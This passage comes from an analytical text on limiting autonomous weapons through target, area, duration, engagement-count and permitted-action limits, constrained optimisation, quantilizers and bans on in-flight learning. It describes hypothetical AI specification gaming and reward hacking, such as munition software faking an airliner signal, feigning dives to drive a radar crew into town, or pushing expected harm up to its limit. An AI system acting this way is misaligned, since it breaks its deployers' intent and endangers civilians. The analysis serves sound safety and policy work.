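A person's status as a lawful target can change within seconds and often depends on intent. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses that protection while doing so. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to raise it. A white flag is also ambiguous, since some states read it as surrender and others as a request to talk. The law also protects soldiers who are unconscious or too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC warns that a swarm unable to recognise any of this might leave no survivors, and that using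 it could breach the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be none.

Article 36 argues that a weapon which selects people by sensor readings reduces them to data points and kills them for having certain measurable characteristics. It considers this morally wrong whether the targets are soldiers or civilians, even if recognition were perfect.

Someone who thinks existing law suffices can reply that enemy soldiers are generally lawful targets. Article 36 accepts that the law might permit a weapon that targets people if its users keep civilians out of the area the whole time it is active. A fenced and guarded border strip might qualify. But a fence does not protect a soldier inside it who wants to surrender, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violating the law.

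The history of landmines also supports a ban on targeting people. In 1996, states tightened the rules on fencing and monitoring minefields and on how long mines could remain active. Most of them soon judged these rules inadequate for anti-personnel mines and agreed in 1997 to prohibit those mines, while anti-vehicle mines remained legal. A rule can therefore treat people and objects differently without banning the whole technology. The distinction has to be enforced, however, because a person will also set off an anti-vehicle mine if its fuse is sensitive enough.

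Excluding people as targets would not keep them from being killed. A strike on a tank kills its crew, and a strike on a radar may kill whoever is standing next to it. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) supports the prohibition but says it would not be enough by itself.

### Which radar?

Suppose the deployers adopt every limit proposed so far. The munition is permitted to attack only air-defence radars, which are military by nature, and its target profile fits them closely. It could still find a radar beside a hospital, a radar that its crew is abandoning, or a decoy that transmits the same signal.

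The radar beside the hospital is a military objective, but attacking it is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Judging that requires information about the hospital, which a profile of the radar does not contain. The abandoned radar is still military by nature, but destroying it may no longer offer a definite military advantage, in which case the radar fails the second legal test. Attacking the decoy wastes the munition and may also harm civilians if the enemy has placed the decoy near homes.

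A weapon that attacks the first match it meets will hit these unusual radars about in proportion to their share of all matching objects. If, for illustration, 20 objects in the area match the profile and three of them are unusual radars, the chance of hitting one of the three is 15%.

Software that ranks the 20 by the chance of a successful attack could do much worse. The 17 ordinary radars move, hide, go silent and have defences around them, so the software might give each a 50% chance. The abandoned radar does none of these things and might get 95%. The decoy might get 90%, because the enemy built it to be found. The radar beside the hospital might get perhaps 80%, because its crew may have stayed put, believing nobody would attack them there. Software that always chose the highest chance would attack the abandoned radar every time. If the deployers found a way to exclude that radar, the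 software would attack the decoy, then the radar beside the hospital, and only then the 17 radars the deployers intended to attack.

Ranking objects by how well they match the target profile does not solve this problem, because a good decoy is built to copy a radar's signature and may match the profile better than a real radar under camouflage netting.

This is an inference from how optimisers behave, and no public test of a weapon appears to have measured it. The danger is much greater with weapons that rank what they find, like Sari's second example, than with the Harpy, which dives once it confirms a match.

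Deployers could set such a weapon to attack the first match, though it would sometimes pass up a better target. Or they could narrow the class, for instance to radars that have both moved and transmitted within the past hour. A radar that meets this condition is unlikely to be abandoned and less likely to be a decoy, but it may still be parked beside the hospital.

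## Limits on area, duration and number of engagements

A target profile for a radar contains no information about what is near the radar, such as a hospital. The deployers can find a hospital before launch on a map or through a drone's camera, but they have to look in the right place, and the surroundings may change before the munition dives. Limits on area and duration reduce mistaken identity, and they also keep the area small enough for the deployers to check and their information recent enough to rely on.

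*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, says the lawfulness of an attack depends fundamentally on whether the commander's assessment of the situation remains valid. A commander may correctly judge a valley to be empty at noon, but that judgment doesn't establish that it will still be empty at two o'clock.

### How quickly the picture ages

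Suppose a drone has just shown that the 50 square km of the tight envelope contain no civilians. Suppose also, for illustration, that civilians enter at random at an average rate of 0.2 arrivals an hour, or one every five hours. The chance that the area is still clear after t hours is

P(still clear) = exp(−0.2t)

This gives 90% after 30 minutes and 67% after two hours. Deployers who wanted to be 99% sure would have about three minutes.

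These figures are for the end of the mission. If the munition is equally likely to strike at any moment, the chance that the area is clear when it strikes averages 95% for the 30-minute mission and 82% for the two-hour one.

The chance that the area is still clear depends on how long ago someone last looked at it, which may have been well before launch. If the drone's pictures are an hour old when the munition takes off, the chance that the area is clear 30 minutes later is 74%, even though the flight is within its time limit. Deployers therefore need to limit the age of their information as well as the length of the flight.

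The model assumes that people who enter the area stay there. If they leave after an hour on average, the chance that the area is clear never falls below about 82%. A time limit then helps little, because the area is about as risky after three hours as after ten. It helps much more against lasting changes, such as a family moving into an empty farmhouse or an aid group opening a clinic.

People may also arrive together. An average of 0.2 people an hour could mean one person every five hours or a column of 100 refugees every three weeks. In the second case, the area is over 99% likely to still be clear after two hours, but a mistake could kill dozens of people. Refugees are most likely to be on the road when there is fighting nearby, which is also when deployers are most likely to launch the munition, so a rate measured in a quiet week would be far too low.

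A time limit can also change how optimising software behaves. If the objective rewards hitting a radar and doesn't penalise hitting anything else, the software may attack a doubtful match in the last minute of the mission that it would have rejected at the start, because little time remains to find a better target. Deployers can prevent this by setting one match threshold for the whole mission.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. SIPRI and the ICRC say it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon directly endangers anyone or anything in the area that fits its target profile. Their view fits the ICRC's demand that commanders assess every possible strike beforehand. It also means that the time limit determines how long the attack lasts, and that those who deploy the weapon must answer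 at launch for the whole attack.

### Area and duration together

Civilians usually have more ways to enter a larger area. If the arrival rate is proportional to area, there would be 0.8 arrivals an hour in the wide envelope's 200 square km. The table shows the chance that each area is still clear of civilians at the end of the mission.

| | After 30 minutes | After 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 square km | 90% | 67% |
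| 200 square km | 67% | 20% |

Quadrupling either the area or the duration has the same effect, and quadrupling both raises the expected number of arrivals from 0.1 to 1.6. With both quadrupled, the chance that no civilian arrives may be higher than 20%. If civilians enter across the boundary, the arrival rate depends on the boundary's length, which only doubles when the area quadruples, and the chance of no arrivals is 45%. The roads probably matter more than either the area or the length of the boundary.

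Both mixed cases give 67%, but they create different problems for the deployers. In 30 minutes the munition can search only a quarter of the large area, and the deployers may not know which quarter, so they have to check the whole area. In two hours it can sweep the small area four times, passing the same farm buildings each time but also anything that has arrived since the last sweep.

Under the two envelopes in the radar hunt, the munition has just enough time for one sweep, so a larger area also means a longer mission. Expected arrivals therefore grow with the square of the area. Halving the area halves the expected number of false attacks but cuts expected arrivals to a quarter.

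Old information about the target makes all of this worse. If the radar's crew can drive at an average of 16 km an hour, the radar could be anywhere within 4 km of its last known position after 15 minutes and anywhere within 8 km after 30, which are roughly the radii of the tight and wide envelopes. Ignoring movement during the search, a munition that arrives after 30 minutes instead of 15 therefore needs the wide envelope, and the chance that the area stays clear falls from 90% to 20%. Getting the munition there sooner may protect the civilians more than any improvement to its sensors.

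The boundary also needs a margin. A munition that hits a radar just inside the area may throw fragments outside it, where nobody has checked for civilians. A munition whose navigation fails may leave the area.

### Keeping civilians out

The chance that an area stays clear of civilians depends on the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long the weapon is active. A time limit shortens that period, and deployers can also lower the arrival rate by choosing a place where few civilians go or by keeping them out.

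The 2020 study counts these measures as controls over the environment of use. It also covers controls over the weapon's settings, such as target types, area and running time, and controls through human–machine interaction, such as a supervisor who can switch the weapon off. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, summarises the environmental controls in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out during the operation.

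The study concludes that users cannot foresee the effects of an attack from their planning assumptions alone where people and vehicles are concentrated and conditions change quickly. Users would have to compensate with tighter limits on time and space and with supervision throughout. According to the study, all but the most static and predictable situations need a supervisor.

Some of the experts who contributed to the study hoped that a weapon could check for civilians itself just before it struck, so that it would matter less if the deployers' information was two hours old. They thought users would need less control over a more sophisticated weapon during an attack. Other experts replied that the law requires people to make judgements about context and value, whatever the weapon can do. A last-second check would help if it worked, but it would have to recognise a clinic in a tent as well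 as one with a red cross on the roof, and a person would still have to decide how much harm to the clinic was excessive. Despite this disagreement, both groups agreed that users should at least have all three kinds of control.

Civilians are easier to keep out of an area at sea or in the air than on land. According to SIPRI, armed forces use radar and radio to tell civilian ships and aircraft to stay out of the area where an autonomous air-defence system is active. This works only if crews have radios, understand the message and can change course. On land, a farmer whose only field lies inside the area may be unable to stay away.

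### Limits on mines

States have put limits like these into law for more than a century, mostly for mines. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, on naval mines that explode on contact, forbids states to lay unanchored mines unless these become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed.

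The one-hour rule limits duration, the mooring limits area, and the torpedo rule allows only one attempt. The hour starts when the crew loses control of its mines, so the rule does not restrict a crew that still controls them.

The convention is much less strict about anchored mines that stay moored. Belligerents promise to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time", which the convention does not define. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zones, but may wait until military needs permit. States that do not yet own suitable mines promise to convert their old ones as soon as possible.

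It is not known how well the one-hour rule works as binding law, because the convention applies only if every state fighting in the war is a party to it. A legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the convention has never been strictly applicable in any war since for this reason. The convention also does not cover modern influence mines, which react to signals such as a ship's magnetic field or noise instead of contact. The study still concludes that the convention has influenced customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty.

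*Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets more exact limits for landmines. States must design and build anti-personnel mines that are scattered from a distance, for instance by artillery or aircraft, so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each of these mines must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

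If an army scatters 1,000 mines that just meet the standard, up to 100 may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and one may still work after 120 days. The backup, self-deactivation, therefore has to disable about 99 of every 100 mines that fail to self-destruct. The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery. This is a sensible backup because a battery runs out even if the self-destruct mechanism fails.

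Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same standard unless they are placed in an area with a marked perimeter. Troops must monitor this area, use fencing or other means to keep civilians out, and clear the mines before abandoning it, unless another state's forces take over these duties. An army that loses the area to enemy action need not continue the protection if this is no longer feasible. Mines that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees may go without the marking and fencing for up to 72 hours if they are right next to the unit that placed them and troops monitor the area to keep civilians out.

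The rules for anti-vehicle mines are weaker. Those scattered from a distance need self-destruction or self-neutralisation and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no failure rates or deadlines for them. According to a United Nations record of the conference that adopted the protocol, China's delegate said that this provision did not prohibit scattered anti-vehicle mines without effective self-destruction. States could also delay meeting the self-destruction and self-deactivation standards for existing anti-personnel mines by up to nine years.

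The protocol's percentages are design standards and do not show how often the mechanisms worked in the field. The ICRC's review of mine law gives no measured failure rates either. Verifying a limit of one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Testers could use far fewer mines by checking the self-destruct mechanism and the backup separately, but only if the two fail independently, and heat or rough handling might damage both.

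SIPRI concludes that the fences and signs around minefields proved ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians. Under the ageing model, one reason may be that mines stay active long enough for someone to get past even a good fence. Suppose a fence stops 99% of the people who would otherwise enter, which cuts the arrival rate from 0.2 an hour to 0.002. The chance that nobody gets in is then 99.9% over a 30-minute mission, but only 24% over 30 days. The poor record of minefields is therefore a weak argument against area limits on a munition that flies for half an hour, but a strong one against leaving an autonomous weapon active for weeks.

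The protocol also prohibits mine users from treating several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. A deployer who applied the same principle to autonomous weapons could not use the presence of three separate radars in a town to justify drawing one large attack area around it.

### Limits in current use

SIPRI reports that for every existing autonomous weapon, a person decides where, when and for how long it can operate and what types of target it can attack. Some of these weapons also deactivate themselves, cancel the mission or self-destruct if they enter a situation their programming does not allow.

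Air forces have long used area limits for crewed aircraft. In a kill box, a block of airspace and the ground beneath it, aircraft may attack surface targets without further coordination. The box speeds up attacks and helps keep aircraft clear of friendly troops and artillery fire. The pilot still has to identify each target. An autonomous weapon in the same box would have no pilot to do this, so its deployers would have to assess every strike it might make there. They could easily treat the box itself as permission to attack.

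Ships carry rapid-fire guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without a human decision on each shot. The crew can limit a gun to certain sectors so that it does not fire towards a friendly ship. But a sector fixed in relation to the ship moves whenever the ship does, so it may cover open sea in the morning and a ferry route in the afternoon. The gun may be active for hours before it fires, so its safety depends more on radio warnings and a crew that can stop the gun than on a time limit.

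Loitering munitions such as the Harpy, which searches an assigned area, are closest to the radar hunt. SIPRI describes loitering munitions as the only real offensive autonomous weapons in use in 2020, and says that users of most of them are supposed to watch the munition or its surroundings and be able to intervene. A munition's fuel or battery limits how long it can fly, but it can keep flying for hours after the deployers' information about the area is out of date. If they want it to stop after 30 minutes, they need a separate timer and must decide whether it should then return, destroy itself or land with a live warhead.

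### Capping the number of engagements

The radar-hunting munition can attack only once, but a drone with six missiles or a gun turret with hundreds of rounds could attack many times before anyone reviewed the first strike.

A cap on the number of engagements does most to limit the worst case. Suppose a weapon makes 20 strikes, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the expected number of wrong strikes is one, the chance of at least one is 64%, and the chance that all 20 are wrong is almost zero. But the errors may have a common cause, such as a target profile that also matches the enemy's ambulances. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that all 20 strikes are wrong and a 95% chance that none are. The expected number is still one, so a tester who looked only at the average could not tell the two cases apart. A cap of five strikes cuts the expected number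 to a quarter in both cases, and limits a common flaw to five wrong strikes before somebody has a chance to notice it.

Later strikes also rely on older information. The weapon's first strike may have made that information outdated, because rescuers and relatives come to the site and drivers avoid the blocked road. Deployers who were well informed about the area at launch may know very little about it ten minutes after the first explosion.

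The Convention on Cluster Munitions already contains a numerical cap. According to the ICRC, it permits certain weapons that release smaller munitions only if each weapon contains fewer than ten of them, to avoid indiscriminate effects over a wide area. Each submunition must be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and must be able to self-destruct and self-deactivate electronically. Because the cap applies to each weapon separately, an army could fire 20 weapons with nine submunitions each, sending 180 over the battlefield, without exceeding it.

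### Twenty weapons within their limits

Suppose the deployers divide the wide envelope's 200 square km into 20 cells of 10 square km and send one munition to each. Every munition can attack one air-defence radar in its own cell. The limits on each munition are much tighter than those on the single munition in the original example.

Suppose a town in the area has four roads out, and the enemy has parked a radar beside a bridge on each. The deployers know that a strike on any one radar would close its road for a day. They accept this because ambulances could use the other three roads. Within half an hour, munitions hit all four radars, and nobody can drive to the hospital outside the town.

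Every munition stayed within its bounds, and the deployers had considered and accepted each strike, but nobody had considered the strikes in combination. There were no unanticipated engagements by the definition used so far. If each of 20 munitions either strikes or does not, there are more than a million possible combinations, before counting the different targets each might strike. The deployers cannot examine that many one by one, so they need a description that covers the group, such as "no more than two roads closed at once", and limits that ensure the group stays within it.

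The scale of an attack can also matter more than any pattern within it. A state that loses one radar near its border might protest, but if it loses 20 in ten minutes, it may conclude that an invasion has begun.

The law gives only partial guidance on whether to assess the strikes together or separately. Some states insist that the military advantage of a strike depends on the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts that deployers can assess related strikes together, as when several munitions attack radars as part of an assault on an enemy's air-defence system, but says that the attack must still be a finite event with defined limits. Otherwise, deployers have to weigh each strike separately. They may be tempted to add up the advantage of all 20 strikes while considering the civilian harm one strike at a time. A commander who counts the collapse of the whole air-defence system as a military advantage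 should also count the loss of all four roads as civilian harm.

The group is harder to predict if the munitions communicate. When they share detections, a decoy that fools one may attract the rest. In complex swarms, interactions between members can produce behaviour that is not apparent in any single member. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a swarm, and thinks that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, which would make them unlawful however they were used.

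Supervising a large group of munitions takes many people. SIPRI cites a formula from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that puts the safe number of people at one per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. For 20 munitions with one warhead each, that is 41 people. An armed force that buys groups of munitions to save on operators is unlikely to assign that many.

A cap on the whole group is more realistic. If the munitions can communicate, they can share a count and stop when it reaches a set number, such as five. But an enemy who jams the link can make the count wrong, so a munition that loses contact has to stop attacking, as if the cap had been reached. Dividing the area into cells works without any link and guarantees at most one strike in each cell. Deployers can also choose not to send munitions to the cells where a second strike nearby would do the most harm.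 In the example, they could send munitions to only two of the four cells with bridges.

The simplest way to cap the number of engagements is to launch fewer munitions at a time. The deployers could send five, check the results and then decide whether to send five more. Each batch would start with up-to-date information about the area, and a flaw common to all the munitions could cause at most five wrong strikes before a person checked the results. But the enemy would have time between batches to switch off the remaining radars and move them, possibly into the town.

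## Limits on permitted actions

Even if deployers send one munition to attack only air-defence radars, in a small area and for half an hour, its software still chooses how to attack, and may pick the approach route, dive angle and warhead setting. If the munition carries a radio for reporting its position, the software might also find that imitating an airliner's identification signal makes the radar's crew hold their fire. Killing an enemy by feigning civilian status is perfidy, which IHL prohibits, but the munition could do this while attacking a permitted target within the set area and time.

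A limit on permitted actions addresses specification gaming more directly than the other limits do, because gaming means reaching the objective by an unwanted method. Limits on target class, area and duration exclude that method only if it involves the wrong object, place or time. The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover before shooting them down again were attacking the right units on the right battlefield. A rule such as "keep firing at a unit until it dies" would have prevented this, but it would also have kept the agents from breaking off a fight they were losing.

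### Allowed and forbidden lists

Deployers can write this limit as a list of forbidden actions or a list of allowed actions. The choice matters most for actions that nobody thought of, because the first list permits them and the second forbids them.

Suppose the munition's software can use the engine, radio, sensors and warhead in 40 different ways. Engineers have thought of 30 of them and judge eight of those unacceptable. If they forbid only those eight, the software can still choose among 32 actions, ten of which nobody has examined. If they instead allow only the 22 acceptable actions, the software can't take the eight unacceptable ones or the ten unexamined ones, even if the engineers don't know those ten exist.

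Mistakes in a list of allowed actions are also easier to find than mistakes in a list of forbidden ones. If engineers leave out an allowed action that the munition needs, the munition fails in trials and someone reports the problem. If a harmful action is missing from the forbidden list, the omission causes no trouble until the software takes that action.

The experiments with language models support the same conclusion. Thaman's technical restrictions did more to stop exploits than the instructions Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used in programming tasks. The two studies used different tasks, so this comparison is only rough.

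A list of permitted actions works only if each item is narrow. "Transmit" would allow a fake airliner signal as well as a position report, so the item should be "send a position report in this format once a minute". "Dive" needs a range of angles and speeds. Some items also need conditions, because a dive that is safe in open country may be dangerous beside a clinic. Checking a condition such as "no building within 200 metres" depends on sensors, which can be wrong. The most dependable way to exclude an action is to remove the hardware for it. A munition without a transmitter cannot imitate an airliner's signal, whatever its software does. If the weapon needs the hardware for a permitted action, it must also have a mechanism that blocks the excluded action in flight.

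### Combinations of allowed actions

A series of individually permitted actions can move an attack into a town. Suppose a munition is allowed to loiter, start a dive and break off a dive. It may well need to break off a dive, as the Harpy does when a radar goes silent. Software trained in simulation might learn that a few false dives frighten the radar's crew into driving to a nearby town for cover, where the parked radar is easy to hit.

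Deployers cannot find such sequences by checking every possible sequence. If the software chooses one of 12 actions at each of ten steps, there are 12^10 possible sequences, or about 62 billion. Halving the number of actions divides this total by 2^10, or 1,024.

| Actions available | Sequences of 5 steps | Sequences of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 248,832 | about 62 billion |
| 6 | 7,776 | about 60 million |
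| 2 | 32 | 1,024 |

A person checking one sequence a minute without a break would need about 115 years to review 60 million. Halving the number of steps leaves far fewer sequences to check than halving the number of actions, so deployers who want a plan they can check should give the software fewer decisions to make as well as fewer actions to choose from.

The reduction to 60 million sequences is still useful for checking by computer. A simulator that ran 1,000 sequences a second would take about 17 hours to run 60 million, but about two years to run 62 billion. It would have to repeat this for every arrangement of roads, people and radars that the deployers thought plausible, and someone would have to specify what it should check for.

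Deployers therefore have to think about properties of sequences, such as "at most one broken-off dive per mission". With six possible actions at each of ten steps, this rule alone excludes about 31 million of the 60 million sequences without anyone having to read them. But it fails if the software learns to frighten the crew with low passes instead. The rule "never dive at a radar that has moved closer to buildings since the munition found it" covers low passes, false dives and any other way of making the crew move into town, because it refers to the result. It also protects a crew that drove into town for its own reasons, so the deployers will lose some attacks they might have accepted.

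A set of such rules is a forbidden list too, but of sequences, and it has the same weakness. The stricter alternative is to approve a pattern for the whole mission, such as "fly to the area, search it once, inspect the radar, then either dive or leave". The software can then adjust the timing and route within the pattern but can't carry out a different kind of mission.

### A budget for harm

Instead of listing what the software may do, engineers can assign a cost to harmful outcomes and limit the total. Researchers call the standard version a constrained Markov decision process. The software looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that solves

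maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

where E stands for the expected value, or average over many missions, and d is the limit. For a weapon, the cost might be the number of civilians killed. The limit applies to whole sequences, so engineers need not foresee which combinations of actions would break it.

The weakness of this formula is that it limits only the average number of deaths. Suppose that d is 0.1 deaths per mission. A plan that kills one civilian in one mission out of ten would meet the limit, but so would a plan that kills nobody in 999 missions out of 1,000 and 100 people in the remaining one, because both average 0.1 deaths per mission.

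Limiting the chance of any death to 1% would make matters worse in this case, because it would reject the first plan and accept the second. It would be better to limit the average number of deaths in the worst 1% of missions. That average is one for the first plan and ten for the second, so a limit of one would exclude only the second. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) cites methods that constrain the probability of a bad outcome and others that constrain a risk measure giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. When harm occurs in only one mission in 1,000, however, engineers would need many thousands of realistic simulated missions to estimate any of these numbers.

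An optimiser also tends to cause as much expected harm as the limit permits. Suppose a safe plan scores 70 and causes no expected deaths, while a risky one scores 100 and causes 0.3. If d limits the average to 0.1, the best policy is to fly the risky plan on a randomly chosen third of missions and the safe plan on the rest. This gives an average score of 80 and an average of exactly 0.1 expected deaths. A commander who read "no more than 0.1 expected deaths" would hardly expect the software to choose a plan with three times that many. Applying the limit to each plan separately would exclude the risky one.

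Common training methods also push the software towards the limit, d. They penalise each unit of harm, raising the penalty while average harm is above d and lowering it while average harm is below d. Engineers who want the software to avoid harm even when it is below the limit can set a minimum penalty.

Researchers usually test such methods on simulated robots. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes a common set of tests, Safety Gymnasium, in which violations include touching or moving hazards, leaving safe regions and exceeding speed limits. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried two new methods on eight of these tasks, where the usual limit on the violation score is 25. Both methods substantially reduced violations compared with unconstrained training and kept competitive rewards. The method that could reach higher rewards was more sensitive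 to the random seed, the arbitrary starting numbers for a training run.

These results are encouraging for robots that can tolerate occasional collisions. They are much weaker evidence about weapons, because the benchmark limits an expected total. If each contact with a hazard counted as 1, for example, a robot could average 25 contacts a run and pass. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* replaces that total with a threshold at each step, equal to 25 × (1 − γ), where γ is a number just below 1 that sets how much the future counts. With γ at 0.99, the threshold is 0.25. A limit at each step leaves the software less room to save its allowance for one severe violation, but engineers still have to choose what to count.

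That choice is the more serious problem for unanticipated engagements. If the cost function counts only damage to buildings on the map, it assigns no penalty to cutting a village's power line or destroying a clinic in a tent that went up yesterday. Like a list of forbidden actions, a cost function lets the software exploit whatever its designers left out.

### Choosing at random among good plans

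Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, proposed the quantilizer, a design that limits harms nobody has listed. It picks at random from the good plans instead of always taking the best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, illustrates the problem with a maximiser that is told to make money on the stock market and does so without considering whether it causes a crash.

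A quantilizer starts from a baseline probability distribution over the plans that humans might make. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, in proportion to how likely a human would be to choose it. The quantilizer imitates people if q is 100%, and becomes a maximiser as q approaches zero.

The safety guarantee follows in one step. Keeping only a fraction q of the baseline makes each remaining plan 1/q times as likely as before, and each discarded plan impossible. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so for any cost that is never negative,

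expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the human baseline

With q at 10%, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of human planners. This bound covers every kind of harm, including harms that nobody wrote into a cost function, whereas a constrained optimiser has no comparable guarantee.

The next table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 plans, in which the ten gamed plans score highest. The baseline treats all plans as equally likely.

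| Fraction q | Ten gamed plans among 1,000 | One gamed plan among 991 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% |
| Maximiser | 100% | 100% |

At a q of 10%, the quantilizer picks from the top 100 plans, ten of which are gamed, so the risk is 10%. Once the deployers have excluded nine of the gamed plans, it falls to about 1%. An incomplete set of bounds is therefore worth much more around a quantilizer than around a maximiser, whose risk stays at 100%. (The top tenth of 991 plans is 99.1 plans. Under the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), the hundredth plan gets a tenth of the usual chance.)

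In this example, a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a weak optimiser, since a system that took the best of ten random plans had almost the same risks. The quantilizer's weakness is deliberate, though. A faster computer can turn a shallow search into a deep one, but q stays at 10% until somebody changes it.

A quantilizer's safety depends on its baseline distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal of quantilizers with a heap of apples. If only one is rotten, an apple picked at random is very likely safe, even if the person picking can't vouch for any particular apple. The paper then raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. If human planners would choose a plan that endangers villagers 5% of the time, a quantilizer with q at 10% might do so 50% of the time. The risk therefore depends on how often planners would really choose such plans, which is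 hard to estimate for a new type of munition with few past missions. Engineers could train a model to imitate planners, but it would be hard to check how often the model proposed rare but terrible plans.

Repetition also weakens the guarantee. At a risk of 1% per mission, the chance of at least one gamed plan in 100 missions is 63%. If a quantilizer made a fresh choice at each of ten steps within a mission, each choice could multiply the risk by ten, and the overall bound would be ten billion times the human baseline, too loose to be useful. The quantilizer should therefore choose a whole plan at once, which suits a short flight against a fixed target better than a long search for a moving radar.

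Quantilizing can also reduce performance. With q at 10%, the loss is small if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, because the top tenth averages 95. But if only one plan in 1,000 would get through the enemy's defences, the quantilizer picks it only 1% of the time. It is unlikely to pick a rare excellent plan for the same reason that it is unlikely to pick a rare disastrous one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects this kind of restraint to reduce performance significantly, because it restricts all of the system's planning and execution, and doubts that it would be worthwhile. The right value of q is also unclear. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open when a quantilizing agent could adapt its own threshold instead of using a fixed one.

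*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives a more hopeful assessment of shortening the planning horizon, which means rewarding the system only for what happens soon after each action. It reports that Farquhar and colleagues (2025) combined this with feedback on whether an overseer approved of each step, and that the combination could avoid multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents. The false dives are a multi-step trick that earns a reward only after the crew has driven to town, so software trained this way would have no incentive to learn them unless the overseer approved of false dives for their own sake. It could still learn to cut a power line, because that silences the radar at once.

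In another approach, software meets aspirations set for several criteria instead of maximising a single score, as the title of *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) indicates. These aspirations are met only on average, so rare severe events remain possible here too.

Another drawback of choosing a plan at random is that the commander must accept 100 possible plans instead of one. Deployers could avoid this by having the software make the random choice before launch, so that people can review the chosen plan. The munition would then fly that plan or return. This would keep most of the benefit of randomness, and people would know which plan they had approved, at least until the radar moved and the munition had to plan again.

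### No learning after launch

These limits have little effect if the weapon can change them in flight. States have discussed a rule against this in Geneva, in the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS). The *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December 2025 draft, asks states to ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". It also tells states to limit types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements, but its list does not mention permitted actions. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the assurance that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters.

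Learning in flight is dangerous because it invalidates earlier test results. Suppose a munition adjusts its target profile after each apparent match, and the first few matches are decoys. If this raises its false attack rate from 0.001 to 0.005 per square km, the chance of at least one false attack in the wide envelope rises from the 18% that the deployers approved to 63%.

A munition that is banned from learning can still adapt in many ways. It can update its estimate of where the radar is, fly around a storm, dodge a missile and choose among the approaches on its allowed list. In each case it applies the same fixed rule to new sensor readings. Engineers could check that learning was off by saving a copy of the software at launch and later running it on the flight recording. If learning was off, the copy should choose the same actions as the munition did, or choose with the same probabilities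 if the software makes random choices.

That test misses some systems whose behaviour depends on experiences nobody foresaw. Matthias's imaginary Mars vehicle behaves this way late in its mission, but it would pass because a copy with the same memories of the terrain would drive into the same hole. Current language models similarly adapt to whatever text they are working with, without any change to the trained network. Deployers who want to prevent such adaptation have to freeze the weapon's software and also limit what it may remember and for how long.

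States also disagree about which changes the rule should cover. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the Geneva talks, Israel's delegate objected to requiring a human to execute or authorise modifications, arguing that lawful updates may occur within limits set in advance. Israel proposed to bar only modifications that would violate IHL.

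The objection has some force, because an enemy may change its radar frequencies during a mission, and a munition that cannot follow the change will miss a lawful target. But deployers can approve a range of frequencies before launch and assess the munition as if it might use any of them, so that a human has authorised the change. Israel's wording would allow much more. A munition that switched from radars to the trucks carrying their crews' ammunition might break no law, yet nobody who launched it would have considered those strikes. The proposal would also add little to existing law, because attacks that violate IHL are already illegal.

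It is also hard to define how large a change must be to be forbidden. In September 2026, according to another United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks explained that a revised draft used "material" because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. But "material" is ambiguous too. If a weapon extended its search area by 5% ten times, no single step might look material, but the tight envelope would grow from 50 to about 81 square km. Comparing every change with the value at launch would prevent this, and so would setting the permitted range in numbers.

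According to the United Nations transcript of the closing discussions, Türkiye said it understood the rule not to preclude autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human authorised earlier. On a narrow reading, this covers only the adaptation that frozen software still allows. But self-protection can include shooting at whatever threatens the weapon. A munition that dodges a missile stays within its allowed actions, but a drone that fires on the missile's launcher has chosen a new target, so its deployers need to decide beforehand whether launchers are in its target class.

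Armed forces can still let their weapons learn between missions. Engineers would collect mission recordings, retrain the software, repeat the tests and release a new version, which deployers would assess like any other weapon. An enemy who changes tactics daily will stay ahead of a process that takes months, so commanders will be under pressure to shorten the tests.

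## Enforcing the limits during a mission

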